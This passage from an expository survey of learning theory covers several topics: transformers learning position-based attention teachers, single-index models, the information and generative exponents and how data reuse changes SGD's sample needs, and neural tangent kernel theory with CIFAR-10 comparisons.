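Researchers have applied the same design to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives a sequence of vectors called tokens. Its attention step replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, using weights that it normally computes from the tokens' contents and positions.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, studied a single attention layer whose weights depend on position alone. With the $D$ tokens as the columns of a matrix $X$, the teacher is

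$$f^*(X)=\sigma(V^*XS^*).$$

Each column of $S^*$ averages a fixed set of $K$ tokens, $V^*$ is a linear map with $M$ outputs, and $\sigma$ is a ReLU, a Leaky ReLU or the identity. Suitable choices of $S^*$ give a convolutional layer with average pooling, a layer that averages over neighbouring nodes in a graph, or a rule that picks out a few fixed positions. The student has the same form but must learn the averaging pattern, which it computes with a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

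All tokens are independent standard Gaussian vectors, and gradient descent on the population loss starts with every trained weight at zero. Zhang and colleagues proved that the student recovers both $V^*$ and $S^*$. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by an amount of order

$$\frac{K D^4}{\eta T},$$

with matching upper and lower bounds.

The proof is easiest to follow when $\sigma$ is the identity. By symmetry, the student's linear map is always a multiple of $V^*$, so training reduces to the evolution of three numbers. One is that multiple, which tends to 1. The other two determine the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant positions. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the gap must grow without limit, and it grows only logarithmically. Initializing at zero also simplifies the proof, much as it did for the single neuron.

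The student recovers the teacher's parts rather than only matching its outputs on Gaussian data, so the guarantee extends to other inputs. On any distribution whose inputs and labels have bounded second moments, the student's loss eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's. Few theorems about ordinary prediction give a similar guarantee.

The theorem limits the step size to order $1/(MD^{2.5})$, so training takes about $KMD^{6.5}$ steps to reach an excess loss of 1, summed over all positions. For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, that is more than $10^{19}$ steps, even with $K$, $M$ and the unspecified constants set to 1. The lower bound rules out a faster rate at a given step size, but larger steps than the theorem allows might work in practice.

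In the synthetic experiments, with sequences of 20 or 36 tokens and fresh Gaussian batches, the loss fell at the predicted rate of $1/T$. The trained student also did well on inputs from an exponential distribution. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and used its first layer as the teacher. This network classified only about 71% of test digits correctly, whereas linear classifiers exceed 90%. The student's linear map reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the teacher's, and its attention reproduced the pooling pattern except along the top and bottom edges of the images. Patches there are almost always blank, so the student cannot learn from the data how the teacher treats them. Du and colleagues' filters had the same limitation on the same images.

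This student differs greatly from a language model. Its attention pattern is the same for every input, so it cannot locate a particular word or link a pronoun to the right noun. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version whose attention could depend on content, and found that the additional weights barely changed. But attention in their teachers never depends on content, so the student could match them without using it. A language model has many layers and learns from a finite collection of text in which neighbouring words depend heavily on each other. There is also no teacher of known form whose weights it could recover.

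## Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on one direction

For a single ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs, doubling the average of $y\,x$ gives the teacher's weights. If another function takes the place of the ReLU, that average can be exactly zero, and learning can become much slower. Theorists study all such targets together as the single-index model,

$$y=\sigma_*(\langle\theta,x\rangle)+\text{noise}.$$

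The input $x$ is a standard Gaussian vector with $d$ coordinates, $\theta$ is an unknown unit vector, and the link $\sigma_*$ is a function of one variable. The label depends on the input only through the projection $z=\langle\theta,x\rangle$, which is a standard Gaussian variable. A multi-index model has several hidden directions instead of one. The XOR rule has two, and a depth-2 teacher network has at most one per hidden neuron.

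### A test of whether networks learn features

Statisticians used single-index models long before deep learning theorists did. With Gaussian inputs, even ordinary linear regression often finds $\theta$. Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016), in *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, proved that it does so whenever the label and the projection have non-zero covariance, which is true for every non-constant monotone link.

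The model became a standard test for neural networks because methods with fixed features do badly on it. Kernel methods that treat all directions alike need about $d^q$ examples to learn a polynomial link of degree $q$, according to *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024). For $d = 1{,}000$ and a cubic link, that is about a billion examples. Yet about $d$ examples contain enough information to determine the unknowns, which are only the $d$ coordinates of $\theta$ and a few coefficients. A network that succeeds with far fewer than $d^q$ examples must have turned some of its first-layer weights towards $\theta$, which is the simplest case of learning a feature.

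### The information exponent

How hard $\theta$ is to find depends on the link's Hermite expansion. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced the information exponent $p$, which for Gaussian inputs is the order of the first non-zero term after the constant. The exponent is 1 for the ReLU, 2 for $z^2$ and $|z|$, which don't depend on the sign of the projection, and 3 for the third Hermite polynomial, $He_3(z)=z^3-3z$. The cube $z^3$ equals $He_3(z)+3z$ and so has exponent 1, which means that subtracting the linear term $3z$ raises the exponent to 3 and turns an easy problem into a hard one.

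To see why, take a one-neuron learner that is given the link function and keeps its weight vector $w$ at length 1. The overlap $\alpha=\langle w,\theta\rangle$ measures its progress. Two random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so $\alpha$ starts at about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, or 0.03 for $d=1{,}000$. The analysis covers only the half of starts where $\alpha$ is positive. The Hermite term of order $k$ contributes a multiple of $\alpha^k$ to the average product of output and label. While $\alpha$ is small, the loss is therefore about a constant minus a multiple of $\alpha^p$, and the gradient's component towards $\theta$ is about $\alpha^{p-1}$. This component does not depend on the overlap when $p=1$, but starts at only about 0.001 when $p=3$ and $d=1{,}000$.

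The gradient from one example also has a random part, whose squared length is about $d$. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, derive the training time informally from these two sizes. Ignoring constants, a step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta\alpha^{p-1}$ to the overlap. The random part lengthens $w$, and rescaling $w$ to length 1 removes about $\eta^2 d\alpha/2$. The best step size is $\alpha^{p-2}/d$, which gives a net gain per example of

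$$\frac{\alpha^{2p-3}}{2d}.$$

For $d=1{,}000$ and $p=3$, the first example raises the overlap $\alpha$ by about one two-millionth of its value. The gains add up to bring $\alpha$ near 1 after about $d$ examples for $p=1$, $d\log d$ for $p=2$, and $d^{p-1}$ for $p\ge3$.

With $p=3$, that is a million examples. By the same formula, about 750,000 of them are used to raise the overlap from 0.03 to 0.06, while raising it from one half to nearly 1 takes only about 3,000. Ben Arous and colleagues proved this pattern for online SGD, which uses each example once. Their upper and lower bounds on the number of examples agree up to logarithmic factors. For $p\ge2$, the share of the data used in the initial search approaches 100% as $d$ grows.

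### Smoothing the loss

Online SGD needs more examples than the best algorithm that uses only correlational queries, which are averages of the label times a function of the input. The best known lower bound for such algorithms is about $d^{p/2}$ examples. This bound relies on a heuristic conversion of query tolerance into a number of examples, since the tolerance allows adversarial errors and real sampling noise is not adversarial.

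Damian, Nichani and colleagues reached $d^{p/2}$ by changing the loss. At each step, their algorithm averages the loss over many directions at a fixed angle to $w$, then takes the gradient of that average. Each direction is formed by adding to $w$ a perpendicular vector up to $d^{1/4}$ times as long. For $d=1{,}000$ this factor is 5.6, so the directions can be about 80 degrees from $w$.

The averaging shrinks the gradient's random part more than its useful part. For $d=1{,}000$ and $p=3$, the squared signal-to-noise ratio at the start rises from about $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-6}$. The advantage lasts until the overlap reaches $d^{-1/4}$, or about 0.18. The smoothed stage and the ordinary SGD that follows each need about $d^{3/2}$ examples, so the total is on the order of 31,600 instead of a million. In experiments with $p=3$, 4 and 5 and with $d$ from 256 to 8,192, the number of examples grew roughly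 as $d^{p/2}$.

### Changing the labels

A much simpler method works for $He_3$ if the labels have no noise. Discard every example whose label is 2 or less, and average the remaining inputs. Since

$$z^3-3z-2=(z-2)(z+1)^2,$$

a label above 2 occurs only when $z>2$. About 2.3% of examples qualify, and their projections average 2.37. Out of 10,000 examples with 1,000 coordinates each, about 228 remain. Their average has a component of 2.37 along $\theta$ and a random part of length about 2.1 in the other directions, so its overlap with $\theta$ is about 0.75.

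This method replaces the label by 1 if it is above 2 and by 0 otherwise. The new label has a positive covariance with $z$, so its information exponent is 1. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent $s$ as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can give, so $s=1$ for $He_3$. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a polynomial link has $s=2$ if it is even and $s=1$ otherwise. An even link cannot have $s=1$ because it gives the same label for $z$ and $-z$, so no transformation of the label can recover the sign of $z$.

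Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved that efficient statistical query algorithms, which may transform labels freely, need about $d^{s/2}$ examples. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that succeeds with about $d^{\max(1,s/2)}$ examples.

For some links, no transformation of the label lowers the exponent. One is $z^2e^{-z^2}$, for which both exponents are 4. A typical label can come from two sizes of $z$, one below 1 and one above. Their contributions to the average of $z^2-1$, weighted by the probability of each size, cancel exactly for every label. The table shows the resulting counts for $d=1{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

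| Method | Examples needed | $He_3$ | $z^2e^{-z^2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online SGD | $d^{p-1}$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Smoothed SGD | $d^{p/2}$ | 31,600 | 1,000,000 |
| Best statistical query method | $d^{\max(1,s/2)}$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Unlimited computation | $d$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

### The computational-statistical gap

The last two rows differ only for the second link. Theorists call this difference a computational-statistical gap, meaning that the data determine the answer but efficient algorithms need more examples to find it. With unlimited computation, a learner could test a fine grid of directions against about $d$ examples, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$. For $z^2e^{-z^2}$, avoiding that search takes about a thousand times as many examples. For $He_3$ there is no such gap, apart from logarithmic factors, so online SGD needs a million examples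 because of a weakness in the algorithm.

The evidence for these gaps does not prove that no fast algorithm exists. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved the lower bound for statistical query algorithms. Their result extends to all polynomial-time algorithms only if a standard conjecture about low-degree polynomials holds. They also mention an exception that resembles Gaussian elimination for parities. In phase retrieval, where the label is $|z|$, theorists conjecture that noisy labels create a gap between two different multiples of $d$. Without noise, lattice reduction, an algorithm for finding short vectors in regular grids of points, closes that gap.

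Until recently, no gradient method for neural networks matched the third row of the table for $s\ge3$. Lee and colleagues proved a guarantee with about $d^{s-1}$ examples, which is a billion for $s=4$ and $d=1{,}000$. Chen and colleagues combined label transformations with a form of smoothing and reached $d^{s/2}$ for every $s$, up to logarithms, which is about a million in the same case. In their experiments on $z^2e^{-z^2}$, the number of examples needed grew roughly as $d^2$, as predicted. If only $k$ coordinates of $\theta$ are non-zero, with $k$ much smaller than $\sqrt d$, about $k^s$ examples are enough, or 10,000 for $k=10$ and $s=4$.

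### Using each example twice

With the squared loss, SGD gets only correlational information if every step uses a new example. The correlational lower bound of $d^{p/2}$ applies in that case, but many theorists took it as a barrier for SGD in general. Practitioners usually go over their data many times, and two steps on the same example are enough to transform the label, which gives SGD more than correlational information.

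Lee and colleagues illustrate this with one neuron that has activation $\sigma$ and starts at $w=0$. The calculation, which uses only the part of the gradient that involves the label, has three steps.

1. The first step on an example $(x,y)$ sets $w=\eta\sigma'(0)\,y\,x$.
2. The neuron's weighted sum on that same example is now $\eta\sigma'(0)\|x\|^2y$. Since $\|x\|^2$ is close to $d$, this is about $cy$ with $c=\eta\sigma'(0)d$.
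3. The second step moves $w$ in proportion to $y\,\sigma'(cy)\,x$.

Expanding the last expression gives

$$y\,\sigma'(cy)=\sigma'(0)\,y+c\,\sigma''(0)\,y^2+\tfrac{c^2}{2}\sigma'''(0)\,y^3+\cdots$$

The second step therefore contains powers of the label, although the loss has not changed. For $He_3$, the average of $y^2(z^2-1)$ is 36, so squaring the label reduces the information exponent from 3 to 2. The average of $y^3z$ is 324, so cubing the label reduces it to 1. The effect disappears if the second step uses a new example, because the inner product of two independent inputs is only about $\sqrt d$ in size and is independent of the new label.

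Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that two steps on the same batch of order $d$ examples give a non-vanishing overlap if some polynomial of the label has non-zero covariance with the projection. In their experiments, a ReLU neuron with 5,000 inputs and batches of 15,000 examples found the direction for $He_3$ in two steps on the same batch but learned nothing from fresh batches. For the even link $He_4$, neither method made progress in the steps shown. The theorem disproved a 2023 conjecture by Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz that reusing data could reduce the number of examples needed only to $d^{p/2}$.

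A network can have a small overlap with the target direction and still predict poorly. Lee and colleagues proved that a depth-2 network can learn any polynomial single-index target to small error from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm trains the first layer before the second, and the network uses specially chosen polynomial activations. They also trained an ordinary network with 1,024 ReLU neurons on $He_3$. After 16,384 steps that reused the same data, it reached low test error with roughly $d$ examples, while online SGD failed to find the direction even with more than $d^2$.

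Theorists assumed fresh data because each new example is then independent of the current weights, so the Gaussian formulas for averages apply at every step. The resulting rates are correct for online SGD, but for $He_3$ they overestimated by a factor of about $d$ how much data ordinary training needs when it reuses examples. The newer theorems don't fully describe practice either, because they usually assume that the second step on a batch comes immediately after the first, whereas ordinary training returns to an example only after going through the rest of the data.

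### The learning rate

Reusing data doesn't help if the steps are too small. Gradient flow on a fixed training set takes infinitely small steps and reuses every example constantly, yet the best known bounds for it still depend on the information exponent. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) explains that the squared label enters the second step with a coefficient proportional to $c$. If $c$ is small, the signal from this term is weak, and the number of examples needed to detect it grows as $1/c^2$.

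For $He_3$ and $d=1{,}000$, ignoring constants, training needs about 1,000 examples at $c=1$ and 100,000 at $c=0.1$. Below $c=1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.03, the ordinary correlational signal is stronger, and the number of examples needed stays at a million. The first step on each batch therefore needs a learning rate of order $1/d$, close to the largest the analysis allows.

Tsiolis and colleagues also got the same improvement with fresh data. Their alternating SGD uses each example twice, first to update the output weight and then, with the new output weight, to update the first layer. The label enters through both updates, which produces a term in $y^2$. With a large enough learning rate for the output weight, the algorithm learns $He_3$ from about $d$ examples. In a simulation with 50 inputs, the number of examples needed stayed constant while this learning rate was small, then fell as the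 inverse square of the rate, as predicted.

Simultaneous updates do not have this advantage. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved that for a broad range of networks, including deep ones, standard online SGD needs at least about $d^{\max(p-1,1)}$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each step adds a multiple of the current input to every first-layer neuron's weights. While the useful signal is weak, these additions behave like a random walk with no preferred direction, so the overlap stays near $1/\sqrt d$. The proof assumes that rare, very large gradients do not dominate training.

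Earlier lower bounds of this kind applied to statistical query algorithms or to modified versions of SGD, such as one that keeps the weights at length 1. Barzilai and Shamir's proof applies to SGD without such modifications. It assumes that SGD computes each gradient before the current example has changed any weight, so it is consistent with the results on data reuse and alternating updates.

### Exact cancellations and noisy labels

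A generative exponent above 2 usually depends on an exact cancellation. For example, the second-order Hermite coefficient of $z^2e^{-az^2}$ is zero only at $a=1$, so any other positive $a$ reduces the information exponent from 4 to 2. At $a=1.1$ the coefficient is still small, so learning takes a large multiple of $d$ examples, but for large enough $d$ this is far below $d^2$. According to Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, most links with exponents above 2 are similarly unstable, with parity-like problems the main exception. They regard symmetry as a better guide to difficulty. Links without symmetry typically have $s=1$, and even links typically have $s=2$.

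Large gaps return when the labels are noisy, even for links with $s=2$. If the label is $\sqrt\lambda\,\sigma_*(z)$ plus standard Gaussian noise, a small $\lambda$ means a weak signal. For an even link, Defilippis and colleagues define the noise sensitivity exponent $\beta$ as the smallest power for which $\sigma_*(z)^\beta$ has a non-zero second-order Hermite coefficient. With unlimited computation, finding the direction takes about $d/\lambda$ examples, while the best algorithm in a large family of iterative methods needs about $d/\lambda^\beta$.

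For $z^2$, $\beta=1$ and the two counts grow at the same rate. For $He_4$, $\beta=2$, and with $d=1{,}000$ and $\lambda=0.01$ the counts are about 100,000 and 10 million, ignoring constants. Both counts are proportional to $d$, so the gap does not show up in the information exponent or the generative exponent.

### Several hidden directions

In a multi-index model, finding one direction can make another easier to find. For example, the target could be $z_1+z_1z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are projections onto two perpendicular directions. The network can learn the direction of $z_1$ from the first term. Once it has, the product $z_1z_2$ acts as a linear signal for $z_2$. Without the first term, the network would have to learn both directions together from a second-order signal.

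The leap exponent extends the information exponent to such sequences. It is the largest order that SGD must overcome at any stage. The target $z_1+z_1z_2$ has leap 1, $z_1+z_1z_2z_3$ has leap 2, and $z_1z_2z_3$ alone has leap 3. In the settings that theorists have analysed, online SGD needs about $d^{\text{leap}-1}$ examples when the leap is at least 3. Dandi and colleagues showed that reusing a batch removes this requirement for many multi-index targets too, except along directions in which the target has certain symmetries.

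Separating many similar neurons can still require many examples. Defilippis and colleagues considered a target that averages $k$ neurons with the same activation and different random directions. During the search for one neuron, the others act as noise. A learner with unlimited computation needs about $k$ examples per input coordinate, whereas efficient methods need about $k^\beta$ for even activations. For 100 neurons and $\beta=2$, the requirement rises from 100 to 10,000 examples per coordinate.

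### Inputs that are not standard Gaussian

All these exponents depend on the input distribution. The analysis of online SGD relies on two properties of Gaussian inputs: rotating them does not change their distribution, and every projection is again Gaussian. *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data* (Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig, 2023) proves that SGD can still find the direction efficiently when one or both properties fail. The proofs assume that the learner knows the link and that the inputs meet other conditions.

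The orientation of $\theta$ can also matter. Suppose each input coordinate is a fair coin flip with value $\pm1$, and the link is again $z^3-3z$. If $\theta$ points along one coordinate, then $z=\pm1$ and $z^3=z$, so the label is $-2z$, which linear regression learns easily. If $\theta$ is spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates, $z$ is almost Gaussian, and the covariance between the label and the projection is $-0.002$ instead of $-2$. Even then, training can differ from the Gaussian case. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) gives examples, for independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, in which the random fluctuations around SGD's average path differ from those with Gaussian inputs.

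Unequal variances can make a hard target easier to learn. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, but their variance along $\theta$ is 1.1 instead of 1. The label $z^3-3z$ then has a non-zero covariance with $z$. For $d=1{,}000$, averaging $y\,x$ over about 80,000 examples gives an overlap of roughly 0.7. The estimate of a million examples for online SGD depends on $z$ having a variance of exactly 1. Real inputs rarely have equal variance in every direction. Tsiolis and colleagues cite several recent studies of structured covariance, including one by Lorenzo Bardone and Sebastian Goldt on how correlated hidden variables speed up learning.

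Some guarantees require Gaussian inputs even when the link is monotone. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (2025) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm that learns monotone links from adversarially corrupted labels with error within a constant factor of the best achievable. It leaves open whether the same guarantee is possible for all isotropic log-concave distributions, which include the Gaussian and many other distributions with a single peak.

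The information exponent no longer predicts how many samples are needed if the learner chooses the inputs. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) analyses SGD that picks each input near its current estimate of $\theta$. Inputs must have length 1, so a typical projection onto $\theta$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, where the link $z^3$ is almost flat. The initial search therefore takes about $d^3$ trials, even though $z^3$ has information exponent 1 under Gaussian inputs. Any method that fixes its inputs in advance needs at least about $d^4$ trials in the same setting.

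In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers are not Gaussian even if the original data are. Dai and Bruna (2026), in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, studied a two-layer target whose input is $d$ patches of $d$ Gaussian numbers each. The first layer projects every patch onto the same hidden direction and applies a non-linear function. The second layer projects the $d$ results onto another hidden direction and applies the function again. Dai and Bruna proved that online SGD, training both layers at once, finds both directions from about $d(\log d)^2$ examples, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

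The proof requires hidden directions spread over many coordinates, so that a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs is still close to Gaussian. The same argument also covers some non-Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates. The non-linear function must have information exponent 1. With a higher exponent, the useful signal at the start of training is smaller than the error of the Gaussian approximation, and online SGD did not learn the target in the paper's simulations.

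## Very wide networks that behave like kernel methods

The proofs for Gaussian inputs average over the input distribution. Another family of theorems averages instead over the network's starting weights, which are usually random in practice. These theorems assume very little about the data. Gradient descent reaches zero training loss even when the inputs are photographs and the labels are random. However, the theorems require an enormous width, at which the network is close to a linear predictor on fixed features.

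### A linear model inside the network

Write $f(\theta,x)$ for the output of a network whose weights form one long list $\theta$. Near the starting weights $\theta_0$,

$$f(\theta,x)\approx f(\theta_0,x)+\langle\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x),\ \theta-\theta_0\rangle.$$

The right-hand side is not linear in $x$, but it is linear in $\theta$. It is a linear predictor with one feature per weight, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight at the start of training. A kernel method needs only the inner products of such features,

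$$K(x,x')=\langle\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x),\ \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0,x')\rangle.$$

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave this function its name, usually shortened to NTK.

The kernel also governs training. Let $u$ be the list of outputs on the $n$ training inputs and $y$ the list of labels. For gradient flow on the squared loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-H(t)\,(u-y),$$

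where $H(t)$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values, computed at the current weights. This equation is exact for any network, but $H(t)$ usually changes during training. If it stays constant, the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. With eigenvalues 2 and 0.02, the first part falls to 2% of its initial size by time 2, while the second is still at 96%. Jacot and colleagues saw this difference in speed as a reason to stop training early. If every eigenvalue is positive, the training error goes to zero. A network whose outputs start at zero then ends up making the same predictions as kernel regression, $f(x)=\sum_{i,j}K(x,x_i)(H^{-1})_{ij}\,y_j$.

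Random features give a simpler kernel. Freeze a random first layer and train only the output weights. For a very wide ReLU network and inputs of length 1 at angle $t$, the kernel is the angle formula for two neurons under Gaussian inputs, with weights and inputs swapped. Training only the first layer gives a different kernel, which *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) writes as

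$$\frac{(\pi-t)\cos t}{2\pi}.$$

It equals one half for identical inputs, one sixth at 60 degrees and zero for perpendicular inputs.

### Why width keeps the weights near their start

Take the depth-2 network

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\max(0,\langle w_r,x\rangle)$$

with fixed output signs $a_r=\pm1$ and standard Gaussian starting weights $w_r$. If each of the $m$ neurons moves a distance $s$ in the most useful direction, the output changes by about $\sqrt m\,s$. To change the output by 1, each neuron therefore has to move only about $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons.

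On an input of length 1, a neuron's weighted sum typically starts with a magnitude of about 1. Changing the sum by 0.01 can switch the neuron on or off only if the sum started within 0.01 of zero, as it does for about 0.8% of neurons. This network's kernel depends only on which neurons are active on which inputs, so it barely changes, and in the limit of infinite width it does not change.

The factor $1/\sqrt m$ matters as much as the width. If it were $1/m$, moving every neuron by $s$ would change the output by only about $s$, so the neurons would have to move a distance that does not shrink as $m$ grows. Theorists call the $1/m$ scaling the mean-field regime and the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling the kernel or lazy regime.

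Jacot and colleagues proved the corresponding result for deep networks with smooth activations. As the layers become infinitely wide one after another, the kernel converges to a limit that depends only on the depth, the activation and the scale of the initial weights. In this limit, the kernel stays constant over any finite training time.

### A convergence theorem for almost any data

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved convergence at finite width for the depth-2 network above. Their theorem has these conditions:

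- The inputs have length 1 and no two are parallel.
- The labels are bounded but otherwise arbitrary.
- The width is at least of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix.
- The step size $\eta$ is at most of order $\lambda_0/n^2$.

The first condition guarantees that $\lambda_0$ is positive. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the starting weights, every step then multiplies the squared training error by at most $1-\eta\lambda_0/2$.

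The proof combines two statements, each of which supplies what the other needs. They are simplest for gradient flow, ignoring constants and $\delta$.

1. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of $H(t)$ stays above $\lambda_0/2$, the error shrinks exponentially. The gradients then add up to a limited distance, and no neuron moves further than about $n/(\sqrt m\,\lambda_0)$.
2. As long as no neuron has moved further than about $\lambda_0/n^2$, so few neurons switch that the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$.

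If the distance in the first statement is smaller than the one in the second, neither statement can be the first to fail. This requires $\sqrt m$ to exceed $n^3/\lambda_0^2$, and squaring that gives the sixth power of $n$.

For 50,000 examples, $n^6$ is about $1.6\times10^{28}$ neurons. The diagonal entries of the kernel matrix are all one half, so $\lambda_0$ is at most one half, which multiplies this number by at least 16. Requiring 99% confidence multiplies it by another million. Training would also take about 20 billion passes over the data to reduce the squared error by a factor of $e$, even with $\lambda_0$ at its maximum and the unspecified constant set to 1.

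Real data sets easily satisfy the theorem's condition that no two inputs are parallel, but the data assumption is stronger in practice because near-duplicates can make $\lambda_0$ so small that the bound is useless. If just two inputs are 0.01 radians apart, about half a degree, $\lambda_0$ is at most 0.0016 and the required width grows by a factor of more than $10^{11}$. *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (2019) replaces $\lambda_0$ with the smallest separation between inputs. The required width then grows as the inverse sixth power of that separation, so halving the separation multiplies the width by 64.

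### Smaller widths

Later proofs need far fewer neurons. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) proves that gradient descent on a depth-2 network with a smooth activation can fit any labels once the number of weights exceeds about $n^2$, for generic inputs such as random points on a sphere. The bound for ReLUs is somewhat worse.

The same paper points out that a network can fit the labels without training the first layer. With slightly more random features than examples, ordinary least squares on the output weights reaches zero training error for typical data. So for years the theorems about trained first layers required much wider networks than fitting the output weights alone does.

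In the paper's experiments on random inputs and labels, gradient descent succeeded once the number of weights exceeded the number of examples by a constant factor. The table applies each rule to 50,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, ignoring logarithms and unspecified constants.

| Result | Rule | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' theorem | $n^6$ | $1.6\times10^{28}$ |
| Later theorem, smooth activation | $n^2/d$ | 810,000 |
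| Random features, output layer only | $n$ | 50,000 |
| Experiments with random data | a small multiple of $n/d$ | tens |

The last row is extrapolated from small synthetic problems, and photographs may behave differently. Du and colleagues used 1,000 random inputs in their experiments, for which $n^6$ is $10^{18}$. At the widths they could run, wider networks converged faster and their neurons moved less, as the theory predicts.

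### From fitting to predicting

These theorems hold even when the labels are coin flips, so they cannot guarantee anything about performance on new data. Such a guarantee has to use some relation between the labels and the inputs.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* that a sufficiently wide, fully trained ReLU network comes within $\varepsilon$ of kernel regression with the NTK on any given test input, if the network's starting output is small. A width polynomial in the number of examples and $1/\lambda_0$, among other quantities, is enough.

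Yuan Cao and Quanquan Gu bounded the error on new data for a network of depth $L$. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Large Depth Limit* (2019) gives the form of their bound as

$$L\sqrt{\frac{y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}},$$

up to constants. The bound is small if the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which are also the patterns that training fits first. For random labels of $\pm1$ and the depth-2 kernel above, $y^\top H^{-1}y$ averages at least $2n$. The bound then never falls below a constant, however many examples there are, as it should.

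Allen-Zhu and colleagues described a class of targets that wide networks learn under any distribution of unit-length inputs. In the depth-2 case, the target is a smaller network with smooth activations, and SGD trains the first layer of a wide ReLU network to a population loss within $\varepsilon$ of the target's. The required width is polynomial in the target's size, in $1/\varepsilon$ and in a measure of how complex the target's activations are. The sample complexity depends only polylogarithmically on the learner's width, so a wider network needs almost no extra data.

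The smoothness condition largely takes the place of a data assumption. If Daniely and Vardi's cryptographic assumption holds, depth-2 ReLU targets are hard to learn under arbitrary distributions, even for improper learners, so a learning guarantee that covered every such target would need some further restriction.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also proved a version for three-layer networks. The target functions can include products of combinations of non-linear measurements, which they did not know how to compute with two layers. The training procedure is less standard because it adds random noise to the weights, penalizes large changes to them and gradually shrinks the network's output.

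### Kernels against trained networks on CIFAR-10

The kernel of an infinitely wide network can be computed, even though the network itself can't be trained. Arora and colleagues gave the first efficient exact algorithm for convolutional networks and ran it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For $n$ images of $P$ by $Q$ pixels and $L$ layers, the running time grows as $n^2P^2Q^2L$, which is more than $10^{16}$ basic operations for 50,000 images and ten convolutional layers.

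They compared each kernel with a trained network of the same architecture and 1,024 channels per layer. Both used the squared loss, and neither used data augmentation, batch normalization or weight decay, which might have helped the network more than the kernel. With 11 layers and global average pooling, which averages the final features over all positions in the image, the kernel reached 77.43% accuracy and the network 82.92%. Without pooling, the kernel reached 65.90% and the network 69.48%.

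Without pooling, the networks kept improving with depth but the kernels did not. The 4-layer kernel was more accurate than its network (65.52% vs. 60.20%), but by 21 layers the network was more accurate (75.57% vs. 64.09%). Pooling raised the 11-layer kernel's accuracy by more than 11 points without any learned features, so a good part of a convolutional network's accuracy comes from its architecture.

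In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) varied the training methods systematically. The first two columns below show a network trained with small steps and no other aids, and its NTK. The last two allow the aids that practitioners use. For the kernels, they whitened the pixels and averaged predictors trained on altered copies of the images. For the networks, they used altered copies, weight decay, large learning rates and early stopping.

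| Architecture | Plain network | NTK | Improved kernel | Improved network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 58.3% | 62.4% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6% | 77.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |

The kernels outperform the networks in two of the three basic comparisons, but the networks do better in all three when both methods use additional techniques to improve performance. Large learning rates and weight decay take a network out of the kernel regime, so part of the networks' gain comes from violating the theory's assumptions.

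Noise from the random starting weights caused some of the plain networks' deficit. Averaging the outputs of 64 fully connected networks raised their accuracy to about 58%, level with the kernel. All the improved kernels in the table also come from training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network. They beat the corresponding NTKs, which casts doubt on the idea that the NTK captures the benefit of training every layer.

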